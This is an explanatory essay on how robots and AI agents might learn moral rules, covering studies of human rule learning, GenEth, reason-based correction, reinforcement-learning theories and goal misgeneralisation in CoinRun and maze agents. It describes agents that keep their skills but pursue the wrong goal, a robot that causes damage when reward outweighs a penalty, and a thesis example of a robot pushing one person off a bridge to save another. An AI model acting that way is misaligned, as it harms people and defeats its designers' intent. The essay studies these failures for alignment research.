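A rough calculation shows how an overhypothesis could have this effect. Suppose a person has learned nine act-based rules and one consequence-based rule, and so puts the odds that the next rule is act-based at 9 to 1. One example of someone causing the outcome doubles those odds to 18 to 1. If the person first learns three more consequence-based rules, the odds start at 9 to 4, and the same example raises them to only 4.5 to 1.

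The studies show that people's expectations about rules respond to evidence, which makes it more plausible that the bias is learned. But they don't settle where it comes from, because an innate bias that experience can adjust would produce the same results. A designer may care less about the bias's origin than about whether teaching can change it, which the studies show it can. A robot that had learned several broad rules, each covering far more than its first few examples, could reasonably expect the next rule to be broad too, and might then need fewer laptop examples to learn it.

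Narrow rules about acts also fit much of ordinary morality poorly. May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the wide rules that cover these wrongs. A robot whose examples were all breakages it had caused would infer that it may walk past a freezer door that someone else left open. It would not restrict the rule to intentional damage, though, because it never intended to break the vases.

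*Learning social rules* raises a deeper objection. Learning exactly what one is taught makes sense for arbitrary rules, but moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. Someone who understands a rule can ask what purpose it serves and then extend or amend it to serve that purpose better, as legislators do when they close a loophole. If the vase rule exists so that the potter can keep her vases, then catching the falling one serves that purpose too. A learner using the size principle doesn't consider a rule's purpose, because it only locates a boundary that someone else has drawn. May makes a related objection using the example of American attitudes to gay people, which changed across age groups within a few decades. He thinks many people noticed that they couldn't consistently respect their own daughter's relationship and condemn others like it, which is very different from inferring a rule from a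 sample of violations.

Teaching also affects what learners conclude about acts that no rule mentions. *MORAL LEARNING in the OPEN SOCIETY*, by Gaus and Nichols, reports experiments in which people who learned prohibitions tended to infer that whatever was not forbidden was allowed, while people who learned permissions tended to infer that whatever was not permitted was forbidden. If robots generalised in the same way, one that learned only from complaints would assume that laptops were not off limits until someone complained about one. One that learned from a list of permitted acts would leave laptops alone, but it would also avoid many harmless acts.

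### How closely do people follow the size principle?

Partington and colleagues tested whom people think a rule applies to after seeing a few violations. They told 480 adults about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, living on an island of about 100 inhabitants. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether other individuals were also breaking it, which would show whether they thought the rule applied only to that group or to everyone. The researchers varied the group's share of the population across three versions of the study, and in a fourth, only one group lived on the island.

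If the violators come from a group that makes up 20% of the population, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 5, as each vase did. The second column below gives the odds after four violators for a learner who starts with no preference and treats them as independent draws.

| Group's share of the population | Odds in favour of the narrow rule | Trials in which participants applied the rule to that group only | Trials in which they applied it to a member of another group |
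|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 19% | 71% |

(The third column leaves out the 12% of trials with answers that the researchers could not interpret.)

Participants' answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less. At 625 to 1, nearly everyone should have chosen the narrow rule, but only about half did. Partington and colleagues compared the answers with a Bayesian model that had no starting preference and found a possible bias towards inclusive rules. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the sizes of the groups, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of those sizes.

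The ribbon rule was morally neutral, and the experiment concerned whom a rule binds rather than which acts it covers. But the results suggest that human learners start with some preference for wide rules, so a teacher doesn't have to supply all the variety. A robot would have this preference only if its designer or its earlier training had provided it.

People can also learn a moral rule based on a feature with no moral meaning. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, asked 130 adults to imagine that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and would release only the group they chose. The screen showed each group as the face of a die, with human figures inside the spots. Both groups always had the same number of people, but one group was crowded into fewer spots. Some participants got the feedback "correct" for saving the group with fewer spots, and others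 for saving the group with more. Both sets of participants learned their rule well over 30 trials and kept using it in 20 more trials without feedback.

In a second experiment, one of the groups in the final trials was larger. Participants preferred the option that fit their rule when it also saved more people, but they preferred to save the larger group when the rule favoured the smaller one. They already believed that the number of lives mattered, and this limited how far they would follow a rule about spots. A robot that had no information about the value of lives would have kept following the rule.

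### Inducing a principle from ethicists' verdicts

A designer can also ask for more information than "correct" or "incorrect". Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes a program, GenEth, that builds an explicit principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. GenEth begins with no features or duties, and with a principle under which all actions are equally good. For each case, an ethicist specifies which of two actions is right, names a feature that matters, such as harm, and estimates the degree to which each action involves it. The program infers a duty to maximise or minimise that feature, then subtracts one action's score on the duty from the other's to get a difference, Δ.

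The principle sets minimum values for these differences. Suppose there is a single duty, which an action can satisfy (+1), leave untouched (0) or violate (−1). In the only case so far, the right action satisfies the duty and the wrong one violates it, so Δ = 1 − (−1) = 2. GenEth starts with a minimum of −2, which every pair of actions meets, and raises it only as far as needed to exclude pairs in which the first action is not preferable. Excluding the reversed case, where Δ = −2, raises the minimum to −1. Excluding pairs that are equal on the duty, where Δ = 0, raises it to 1. Under the final principle, an action is preferable if it does better on the duty by at least 1. This covers milder cases that GenEth was not given, such as a choice between satisfying the duty and leaving it untouched. A principle that required Δ = 2 would fit the original case but give no guidance on these.

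GenEth looks for the widest principle that no verdict contradicts. This is nearly the reverse of the size principle, by which a Bayesian learner with no starting preference favours the narrowest class that fits the examples. Wider principles cover more new cases but are also more likely to give wrong answers, so Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional.

The main example is a system that reminds patients to take medicine and has to decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take it.

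| Case | Right action | What the case added |
|---|---|---|
| The patient will come to harm without the medicine and refuses it | Notify | A duty to minimise harm |
| The medicine has a small benefit and the patient doesn't want it | Don't notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
| The medicine has a considerable benefit and the patient doesn't want it | Notify | A wider scale for benefit, from −2 to +2 |
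| The medicine has a small benefit and the patient doesn't respond at all | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

The third case looked the same as the second until the ethicist distinguished a small benefit from a considerable one. GenEth detected that two identical descriptions had opposite verdicts and asked the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference. After the third case, its principle was to notify if any of these conditions holds:

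- Δ for harm is at least 1.
- Δ for benefit is at least 3.
- Δ for harm is at least −1, Δ for benefit is at least −3, and Δ for autonomy is at least −1.

In the second case, notifying the overseer makes no difference to harm (Δ = 0), scores 2 higher on benefit (1 − (−1) = 2), and scores 2 lower on autonomy. None of the conditions holds, so the system leaves the patient alone. If the benefit is considerable, the benefit difference rises to 2 − (−2) = 4, and the system notifies the overseer.

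Anderson and Anderson checked the result against a principle from their earlier research that had agreed with a consensus of ethicists, and the two gave equivalent answers for this dilemma. The earlier program started with the duties and their scales already in place, so the match shows that GenEth can reach equivalent answers with less built in. But reproducing a known answer is a modest test, and the cases all came from a single dilemma.

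Suppose an ethicist teaches GenEth about the carrying robot. The first case is a vase on the short route, and she enters "damage to someone's property" as the relevant feature. The resulting principle immediately covers laptops and rugs too, because the program's description of the case doesn't include vases. The ethicist generalised from vases to property when she named the feature. If she had entered "broken vases", the program would have generalised from cases with few broken vases to cases with many.

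### Correcting a robot's reasons

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis, gives a robot a set of rules that link facts to obligations and lets a person correct them. The robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge over a dangerous river. People on the bridge may fall in, or the robot may knock them in, and they drown unless the robot rescues them. A "moral judge", who could be a group of people with a stake in the system, gives the robot feedback on particular cases.

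One correction goes as follows:

1. The robot's theory contains a single rule, that if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off.
2. Someone falls into the water. The robot registers this fact, but no rule mentions it, so the robot derives no obligation and carries on with its delivery.
3. The judge informs the robot that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue.
4. The robot adds a rule that if someone is in the water, it must rescue them.
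5. The next time someone falls in, the robot derives the obligation and interrupts the delivery. A network trained for rescues takes over.

The rules are *default rules*, which hold unless something overrides them. If someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person, the robot may be unable to meet both obligations, and further feedback from the judge can teach it which takes priority. In the thesis's example, a robot that ranks rescue higher pushes one person off the bridge to save another. The thesis describes this as arguably sound reasoning, though many people would disagree. A ranking between two kinds of reason also leaves out consequences and probabilities, such as how many people are in danger and how likely the rescue is to succeed. The thesis discusses this as an objection to its approach.

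The prototype ran in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and one with more states. It learned its reasons from feedback and then acted on the obligations it derived from them. The thesis reports that the reason-based design showed promise in a comparison with multi-objective reinforcement learning, the approach Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, but that the experiments revealed limitations in the architecture and in this first implementation. The judge was a program that followed its own rules, so the results are good evidence that the correction procedure works with a consistent judge, but little evidence that it would work with a panel of people who disagree or give a bad reason for a good verdict.

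A single correction is enough here because the judge gives a reason along with the verdict. When the potter only shouts "no!", the robot has to work out which class of actions she means, and three corrections about vases will lead it to the wrong one. If she explains that the vase belonged to her, her explanation identifies the class. According to the thesis, a learned theory applies in any context with the same morally relevant facts. A robot that had learned "if this would damage someone's property, avoid it" should then spare the rug when it starts mopping, provided it can tell that water will damage the rug and that somebody owns it. If the judge had mentioned only the vase, the robot would still have learned a rule about vases, but after one correction instead of three.

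### Where do the candidate classes come from?

Both systems depend on a vocabulary that can express the morally relevant features. So does the Bayesian calculation, since a rule missing from the robot's list starts with a probability of zero and stays there whatever the evidence. Even the participants in Nichols's experiments already had concepts of causing, intending and breaking a rule. His theory assumes these concepts and explains how the participants chose between rules built from them.

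Suppose the robot has words for vases, laptops and rugs but none for ownership. After complaints about three vases and a laptop, it can still combine its words into a rule against "breaking vases or driving over laptops". This rule covers only 5 kinds of act and fits every case. The size principle favours it over the property rule by a factor of 4 for each of the four cases, or 256 to 1. Even a robot with the concept of ownership would therefore end up with only a list of past complaints, unless it started with a preference for simpler rules.

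Suppose each "or" in a rule makes the robot's starting odds on that rule 1,000 times worse. The property rule is then favoured over the list by about 4 to 1. If the next complaint is about a rug, the list needs a second "or" and covers 6 kinds of act, and the odds for the property rule rise to about 2,400 to 1. Varied cases therefore quickly favour the property rule, but only if "belongs to someone else" counts as one simple feature. If the robot had to build ownership out of positions, colours and shapes, the property rule would need so many "ors" that the list would be simpler.

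GenEth has a partial remedy because it can detect when its vocabulary is too poor. If soaking one rug is wrong and soaking an identical rug is fine, the program reports a contradiction and prompts the ethicist for a difference. The ethicist can then add that the owner had thrown the second rug away. A person still has to think of entering both cases and then supply the missing feature. Likewise, the reason-based robot can use a judge's correction only if it can detect the fact the judge names.

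A vocabulary that works for damage may be useless for another class of wrong action. Suppose the robot arrives late, falsely blames the lift, and gets a complaint. Deception involves what the robot believes and what it leads someone else to believe, and a robot with words only for objects, owners and damage can't express either. After several such complaints, it might well conclude that it shouldn't mention lifts, instead of learning that it shouldn't deceive people.

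## Do people learn moral prohibitions from consequences?

People treat whole classes of actions as wrong. If they learned to do so from how their actions affected others, a robot might be able to learn the same way. In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each argued that ordinary reinforcement learning helps to explain why some actions seem wrong to people even when those actions would do more good than harm.

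### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

The theories start from two versions of the trolley problem. Most people accept flipping a switch so that the trolley kills one person on a side track instead of five on the main one. But about 90% of people say it is wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even when that is the only way to save the five.

Cushman argued that the choice to save five involves feeling too, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to act unless they also care about the people. He therefore thought an earlier theory, which explained the difference as emotion overruling reason, was too crude. In his theory, model-free learning attaches value to actions, while model-based learning attaches value to outcomes. Pushing people, on the playground or in films, has usually ended with someone hurt and someone punished, so pushing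 has a low stored value, while flipping switches has no such history. Model-based learning predicts that four more people will survive whether the man is pushed or the switch is flipped. The two systems' evaluations therefore conflict for pushing the man but not for flipping the switch.

The carrying robot that avoids the potter's corner after she has cleared the bowls away relies on a stored value of this kind. Similarly, a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing it after eating its fill.

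Cushman allowed the actions in his theory to be quite abstract, so a person might store a value for "harm a person" as well as for "push". Otherwise the theory could not explain why people also condemn poisoning someone's drink to save five others, since putting a substance in a drink has not usually led to harm. But a learner can store a value for "harm a person" only if it already has the concept of harm, just as the robot needs a concept of ownership.

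Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, added a third, Pavlovian system, which produces automatic responses such as holding back when something bad seems likely. She compared the three systems to experts who each vote for an action. She also suggested two ways people could come to assign a low value to acts they have never performed, such as shooting someone. They might learn it by watching others, or the model-based system might simulate the act and use the simulated result to train the model-free one. A robot could train itself the second way by simulating collisions overnight and updating its table as if the bowls had broken.

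### Harmless acts that feel bad

If people attach value to an action itself, the action should feel bad even when they know it will do no harm. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend attacks, such as pointing a fake gun at an experimenter or smacking a baby doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew that nobody would be hurt. Watching someone else perform the same acts produced a weaker reaction. An onlooker can imagine the injury just as easily, so the discomfort seems to come from performing the action rather than from picturing its usual result.

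To look for a link with moral judgement, Cushman and two co-authors then asked people how upset they would be by harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by bad outcomes, such as seeing a footballer break a leg. People who disliked the harmless acts more were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several. Dislike of the bad outcomes predicted this condemnation poorly or not at all.

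### Ayars's three objections

The psychologist Alisabeth Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, doubted that these findings were enough, because people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Her example is Sam, who goes to the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam had expected a pleasant coffee, so his prediction error is very large, and he may never go to a café again. But he is unlikely to blame other people for going. The participants with the fake gun also felt uncomfortable, and presumably none of them thought they had done something wrong.

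Ayars suggests that people must also recognise that an action breaks a moral rule. This would explain the link between disliking stage stabbings and condemning real killing, since someone who takes the rule against killing seriously may be prone to both. She accepts that model-free aversion might still contribute, for instance by giving the rule its emotional force. But this mixed theory needs moral rules, and part of the appeal of Cushman's theory was that it did without them.

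Another objection is that if aversion to pushing comes from bad experiences of pushing, people with different experiences should judge the footbridge case differently. Boys use physical force more than girls do and see more violence on television and in games, so men should condemn pushing the man more strongly than women do. A study of 8,778 people found that men condemned it slightly less. People from different cultures and levels of education also encounter different amounts of violence, yet they give much the same answers, and children condemn the push by the age of three. People also object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, though few of them can have had bad experiences with poles.

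A defender could reply that even a sheltered childhood includes enough shoving to teach the lesson. That is possible, but comparing groups can't test the theory if everyone has had enough experience. The defender could also say that girls are innately more averse to violence, which would make up for their having less experience of it. Ayars answers that the aversion would then come from something other than learning.

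Ayars's remaining objection is about intention. People judge it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than to kill someone as a foreseen side effect. Cushman's explanation is that using the heavy man's body to stop the trolley requires the goal "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly in the past, while sending the trolley down the side track requires only the goal "divert a train". But whoever flips the switch also knows that a person will die, so the explanation works only if intended harm has turned out worse in the past than foreseen harm, or if the model-free system ignores harm that is merely foreseen. Ayars finds little support for either. For example, a child who grabs something from a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, usually gets told off, as a child who breaks things on purpose does.

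This matters for the robot because it never aims to break a bowl. If stored values attached only to goals, it could break bowls for years without learning anything about damage itself.

Crockett explains the same distinction differently, and Ayars grants that the objection applies less to Crockett's account. Crockett suggests that people tend to stop following a line of thought when it reaches something awful. Suppose that each life saved counts as 1, each death as −1, and that people give half weight to a death and to everything that follows from it. Without this tendency, killing one person to save five is worth 5 − 1 = 4. When the man is on a side track, the rescue doesn't depend on his death, so only the death gets half weight and flipping the switch seems to be worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. When the man's body has to stop the trolley, the rescue follows from his death, so both get half weight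 and the plan seems to be worth only 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. On this account, the difference comes from a reflex that distorts planning, and people don't have to learn that reflex from past harms.

### Learning which choices hurt a stranger

Later experiments tested more directly how people learn from harm. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) compared learning to protect oneself with learning to protect a stranger. Participants chose between two images. Each image led to one of two coloured zones about 70% of the time and to the other about 30% of the time. There they chose between two more images, which led to either an electric shock or no shock. The chances of a shock kept drifting, so participants had to keep learning. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant and in others for the stranger, and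 each received a tenth of their shocks at the end.

The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose the left image usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner switches to the right image, because pain followed the left one. A model-based learner picks the left image again, because the right image usually leads to yellow.

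The 36 people in the analysis made 272 choices each and used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. On a scale from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based, they averaged 0.55 when learning for themselves and 0.45 when learning for the stranger. The difference arose because they more readily abandoned a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, even when the choice had led to the shock only by chance. They responded equally fast in both conditions and caused about as many shocks to the stranger as to themselves. Lockwood and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that participants were just making less effort for someone else, though they don't rule it out.

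This fits the theory that people learn to avoid harming others partly by storing low values for harmful acts. In an exploratory analysis, participants who more firmly rejected harming an innocent person to help several others tended to rely more on model-free learning when choosing on the stranger's behalf. The correlation was moderate (0.37), and a sample of 36 is small for this kind of analysis. Another result fits the theory less well. If model-free learning makes actions themselves seem wrong, people who rely on it more should also be more inclined to judge actions by how unpleasant they would be to perform. Lockwood and colleagues found no significant link between the two, but they did find links between model-free learning and judging actions by how much suffering they cause.

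The experiment also provides little evidence about how people acquire a prohibition. The participants already believed that shocking a stranger is bad, and had to learn which pictures led to shocks. The carrying robot would be in the same position if it already had a penalty for breakages and had to learn which of two corridors had bowls in it.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people different moral experiences and measured what they learned. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each faced 13 dilemmas based on real events. One option followed a moral rule and the other broke it for an apparently greater benefit. After each choice, participants read what happened.

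In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people behind him escape. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to a group, and what happened next depended on that group.

| Group | If the participant pushes him | If the participant doesn't push him |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning succeeds | He dies and the others get out | He goes on blocking the ladder, and he and the others die |
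| Rules succeed | The ladder falls with him, and he and the others die | He falls off by himself and dies, and the others get out |

The other 12 dilemmas worked the same way, so one way of deciding always turned out well for each participant and the other always turned out badly. The dilemmas involved different rules, including rules against killing, fraud and making animals suffer.

The first experiment had 387 participants. When the cost-benefit option turned out well, the share of people choosing it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following rules turned out well, the share choosing the cost-benefit option fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Afterwards, the people who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed also agreed more with statements that it can be right to harm some people for the good of others. The difference between the groups was medium-sized (0.56 standard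 deviations).

These experiments partly answer Ayars's complaint that nobody had shown different histories producing different judgements. Participants were randomly assigned to see different consequences, whereas men and women differ in many ways besides how often they have pushed someone. But the experiments don't support the rest of Cushman's theory. They changed how much people relied on rules in general, and nobody measured whether pushing in particular had become more or less repugnant. Participants' ratings of how morally right each proposed action was also changed less reliably than their choices. The ratings didn't change significantly in the second experiment, although an analysis of all the experiments together found an overall effect.

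### Learning about actions or about ways of deciding

A participant who refuses to push the man and sees the passengers saved could draw at least two lessons: that it is better not to intervene, or that it is better to follow moral rules. In another dilemma, a vet has to decide whether to quit a job that involves experiments on animals. Someone who has learned not to intervene will stay in the job, while someone who has learned to follow rules will quit. The proposed action was the cost-benefit option in eight of the dilemmas and the rule option in the other five, so the researchers could tell from a participant's choices which lesson fitted better.

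They call learning about ways of deciding *metacognitive learning*. In the model-based version, the learner keeps a tally of good and bad outcomes for each way of deciding. Suppose a participant starts as if she had already seen two good and two bad outcomes from each, so that both seem 50% likely to turn out well. She then follows a rule three times with good results and uses cost-benefit reasoning once with a bad one. Her estimate for rules rises to 5/7, or about 71%, and her estimate for cost-benefit reasoning falls to 2/5, or 40%. The model turns the gap between the estimates into a probability of following the rule next time:

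P(rule) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (0.71 − 0.40)))

Here τ sets how strictly she picks whatever looks better. If τ is 5, she follows the rule about 83% of the time.

In the model-free version, she keeps one value for each way of deciding and updates it by prediction error, as the robot does for its routes. The reward is her own rating of how good the outcome was. The models of *behavioural learning* use the same arithmetic but keep tallies or values for acting and not acting, instead of for each way of deciding. The table shows the estimated share of participants whose choices each type of model explained best in the last three experiments.

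| Experiment and group | Learned about ways of deciding | Learned about acting or not acting | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, cost-benefit succeeds | 89.4% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 2, rules succeed | 27.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| 3, cost-benefit succeeds | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 3, rules succeed | 35.8% | 60.8% | 3.4% |
| 4, cost-benefit succeeds | 85.5% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 4, rules succeed | 41.9% | 53.5% | 4.6% |

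Nearly everyone learned something, but far fewer people learned to trust rules in general than to trust cost-benefit reasoning. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there are many moral rules but only one cost-benefit strategy. Learning from the ferry dilemma that killing backfires doesn't help someone decide whether to buy stolen financial records.

A designer would want the carrying robot to learn lessons about a class of actions, such as "killing backfires". The models leave out such lessons. In them, people can learn only about acting in general or about rules in general, which Maier and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption. Some of the participants counted as learning whether to act may therefore have been learning about killing or fraud. An experiment that kept the same rule across many dilemmas would test this better.

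### What carried over

If people learn a way of deciding, the lesson should also affect choices very unlike those on a sinking ferry. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and participants generally saw donating to it as the cost-benefit option. The other supports conventional research. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 from the other group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 834 people and three pairs of charities, the researchers couldn't detect a difference in donations across all participants, though the groups' moral convictions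 again differed.

The differences were much clearer among participants whose choices showed strong evidence of metacognitive learning. For them, the third experiment found an effect on donations as well as on convictions. The fourth tested whether the effect would persist in a different setting. Participants faced the dilemmas in a study run by one university and then, about two hours later on average, took part in what looked like an unrelated study run by another. Convictions and donations both still differed among metacognitive learners, so these participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

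Maier and colleagues conclude that only metacognitive learning transfers. The pattern fits their theory, but the study did not assign people to one way of learning or the other. The metacognitive learners also took the dilemmas more seriously and reacted more strongly to the outcomes, which could have changed their convictions by itself. Sorting people by their choices can also bring back differences that random assignment had removed. For example, people who already favoured rules may have been more likely to look like metacognitive learners in the group where rules succeeded. The comparisons between whole groups don't have this problem, and they support transfer to moral convictions much better than transfer to donations.

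### Which system did the learning?

If Cushman and Crockett are right, people who see rule-breaking end badly should come to find rule-breaking itself more unpleasant. To test this, Maier and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to imagine pulling the trigger of a prop gun in a play. Those who had seen rule-breaking end badly were no more upset by imagining this than the others. But in new dilemmas, each group expected better results from actions that followed the approach that had worked for them, whether that was following rules or cost-benefit reasoning. Participants thus seem to have learned what results to expect from each approach, which is model-based learning.

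However, this is only weak evidence against model-free learning. Most people have a lifetime of aversion to guns, which 13 short stories may not shift. People who had come to dislike a way of deciding might also have predicted bad results afterwards to justify their dislike.

*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* describes a better test that adapts the two-step method to a trolley-type dilemma. In each of 125 trials, participants chose between following a moral rule, such as obeying authority, and cost-benefit reasoning, such as saving the larger group. As in the shock experiment, each choice led to a common or a rare transition, and then to a good or bad outcome with some probability. Participants used both model-based and model-free learning. This makes it more plausible that people can attach value directly to a way of deciding, as Cushman thought they did to actions,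 but it doesn't show that people learn a lifelong horror of pushing someone off a bridge in this way.

### What people already cared about

The participants in these experiments all knew already that drowning is bad. They rated the outcomes themselves, and the experiments worked because nearly everyone would rather see the passengers saved. They learned from consequences how to get results they already wanted.

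Cushman drew on a theory by the psychologist James Blair that most children find other people's distress unpleasant without having to learn to. A child who hits someone and sees him cry therefore gets something like a penalty, even if no adult is watching. Blair's evidence included findings that people with psychopathy react less to others' distress and also have difficulty learning to avoid actions that end badly. If he is right, consequences can teach a prohibition only to someone who is already sensitive to the harm. The robot's equivalent of this sensitivity is the designer's penalty for breakages.

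Children learn moral prohibitions from instruction as well as from consequences. Crockett notes that parents and society tell them that hurting people is forbidden and warn them about what will happen if they do it. Nichols's experiments show that people can also learn a rule from a few examples of others breaking it. It is therefore hard to say how much of an adult's aversion to harming others comes from having caused harm.

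Even when people clearly learn from consequences, what they learn can weaken a prohibition as easily as strengthen it. Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people would stick to moral rules after seeing them lead mostly to bad results. Their participants were reading stories, and nobody knows whether the effect would last longer than a few hours. But a robot that carries bowls and learns in the same way could lose its constraint against breaking them after several trips in which breaking them happened to turn out well.

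## Do norms learned in one task carry over to another?

Once the carrying robot reliably avoids damaging the potter's bowls, its owner may have it mop the floor and expect it not to damage her rug either. It might still damage the rug, for several reasons.

A norm may fail to carry over because the harm looks different in the new task. A robot that has learned not to crack or shatter things, for example, has not learned to avoid soaking a rug. The robot may also recognise the damage but cause it anyway because the reward exceeds the penalty, as it did on urgent orders.

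The robot's earlier training may also be consistent with several different rules. If the bowls were always in the same corner, the robot may have learned only to avoid that corner, in which case it will still ruin the rug.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels varied so much that the agent had to become generally good at jumping and dodging because it couldn't memorise a route. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but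 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct throughout, but running right had always earned the same points as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, this agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

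A little variety in training can fix this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in tests, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which gave it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow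 gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

These agents learned what to seek rather than what to avoid, but a penalty is just a negative reward, so prohibitions can be ambiguous in the same way. A robot that has learned only to keep out of the potter's corner could look well behaved for years.

### Looking for the revealing cases

Rare exceptions don't always correct a wrong rule. Suppose the bowls stand in the corner on 99 trips out of 100 and on the long route on the remaining one. On that trip, a robot that avoids the corner takes the long route, breaks the bowls and scores 10 − 10 = 0, when it would have scored 16 on the empty short route. This mistake lowers its average score by only 0.16 points per trip. If training stops once the robot is within 0.2 points of the best possible average, it can go on avoiding the corner instead of the bowls.

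In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They scale each agent's total reward to lie between 0 and 1. An agent can then pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as trained if the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

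Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a situation and what the best policy would get there. A second program, the adversary, picks training situations that make the agent's regret as large as possible. In the workshop, it would put the bowls on the long route every time, so the robot would lose 16 points per trip from its mistake instead of 0.16, and would have to learn to look for the bowls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum, its reward will be within that same margin of the best possible in any later mix of the same situations. In their grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly drawn layouts led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods did better, though some agents still learned the wrong goal.

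The proof covers only situations the adversary can create, and it assumes the reward is right in all of them. The method would help a robot that has confused bowls with corners, but it wouldn't help with the rug if the adversary had no rugs to place or the reward function had no penalty for soaking one.

### A penalty learned across many tasks

Training on several tasks is another way to get variety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposes learning an impact penalty from many tasks, whereas attainable utility preservation defines one by hand. The agent would keep what it learns about side effects separate from what it learns about each task, and carry over only the part about side effects when the task changed. The paper argues that side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs,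 but neither should knock over the furniture.

This could deal with the potter's corner. If the robot breaks bowls in the corner while carrying, a vase by the window while sweeping and a laptop on a desk while dusting, no rule about one location would cover all three accidents. But none of these tasks involves water, so they would teach the robot little about it.

A direct test would train a penalty on several tasks, freeze it and measure the damage an agent does in a new task. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. Researchers have worked more on a related idea, in which a model learns norms from text before the agent learns any task.

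### Norms from a children's comic

*Goofus & Gallant* is an educational comic strip about two boys. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the strip provides labeled examples of normal and abnormal conduct. Frazier and co-authors trained a classifier on the strip's text. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that the classifier was up to 90% accurate on the strip and, without further training, 83% and 85% accurate on two quite different collections of text.

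Al Nahian and colleagues then used the classifier to steer agents in three small text-based worlds that it had not been trained for. Two of their agents multiplied the task reward by a score from the classifier. A third left the reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the available actions before each choice.

| World | What the agent could do | Agent without the classifier | Agents with the classifier |
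|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Help teammates before a game, at no cost to the task | Learned that helping was unnecessary | Two of the three chose normative actions about 40% of the time |
| Superhero | Stop a bank robbery peacefully, or by a shorter violent route | Favoured violence | The multiplying agents were almost always peaceful, the re-ranking agent less consistently |
| Post office | Help customers, at the cost of credit for stamping forms | Didn't help | The multiplying agents almost never helped, the re-ranking agent helped much more |

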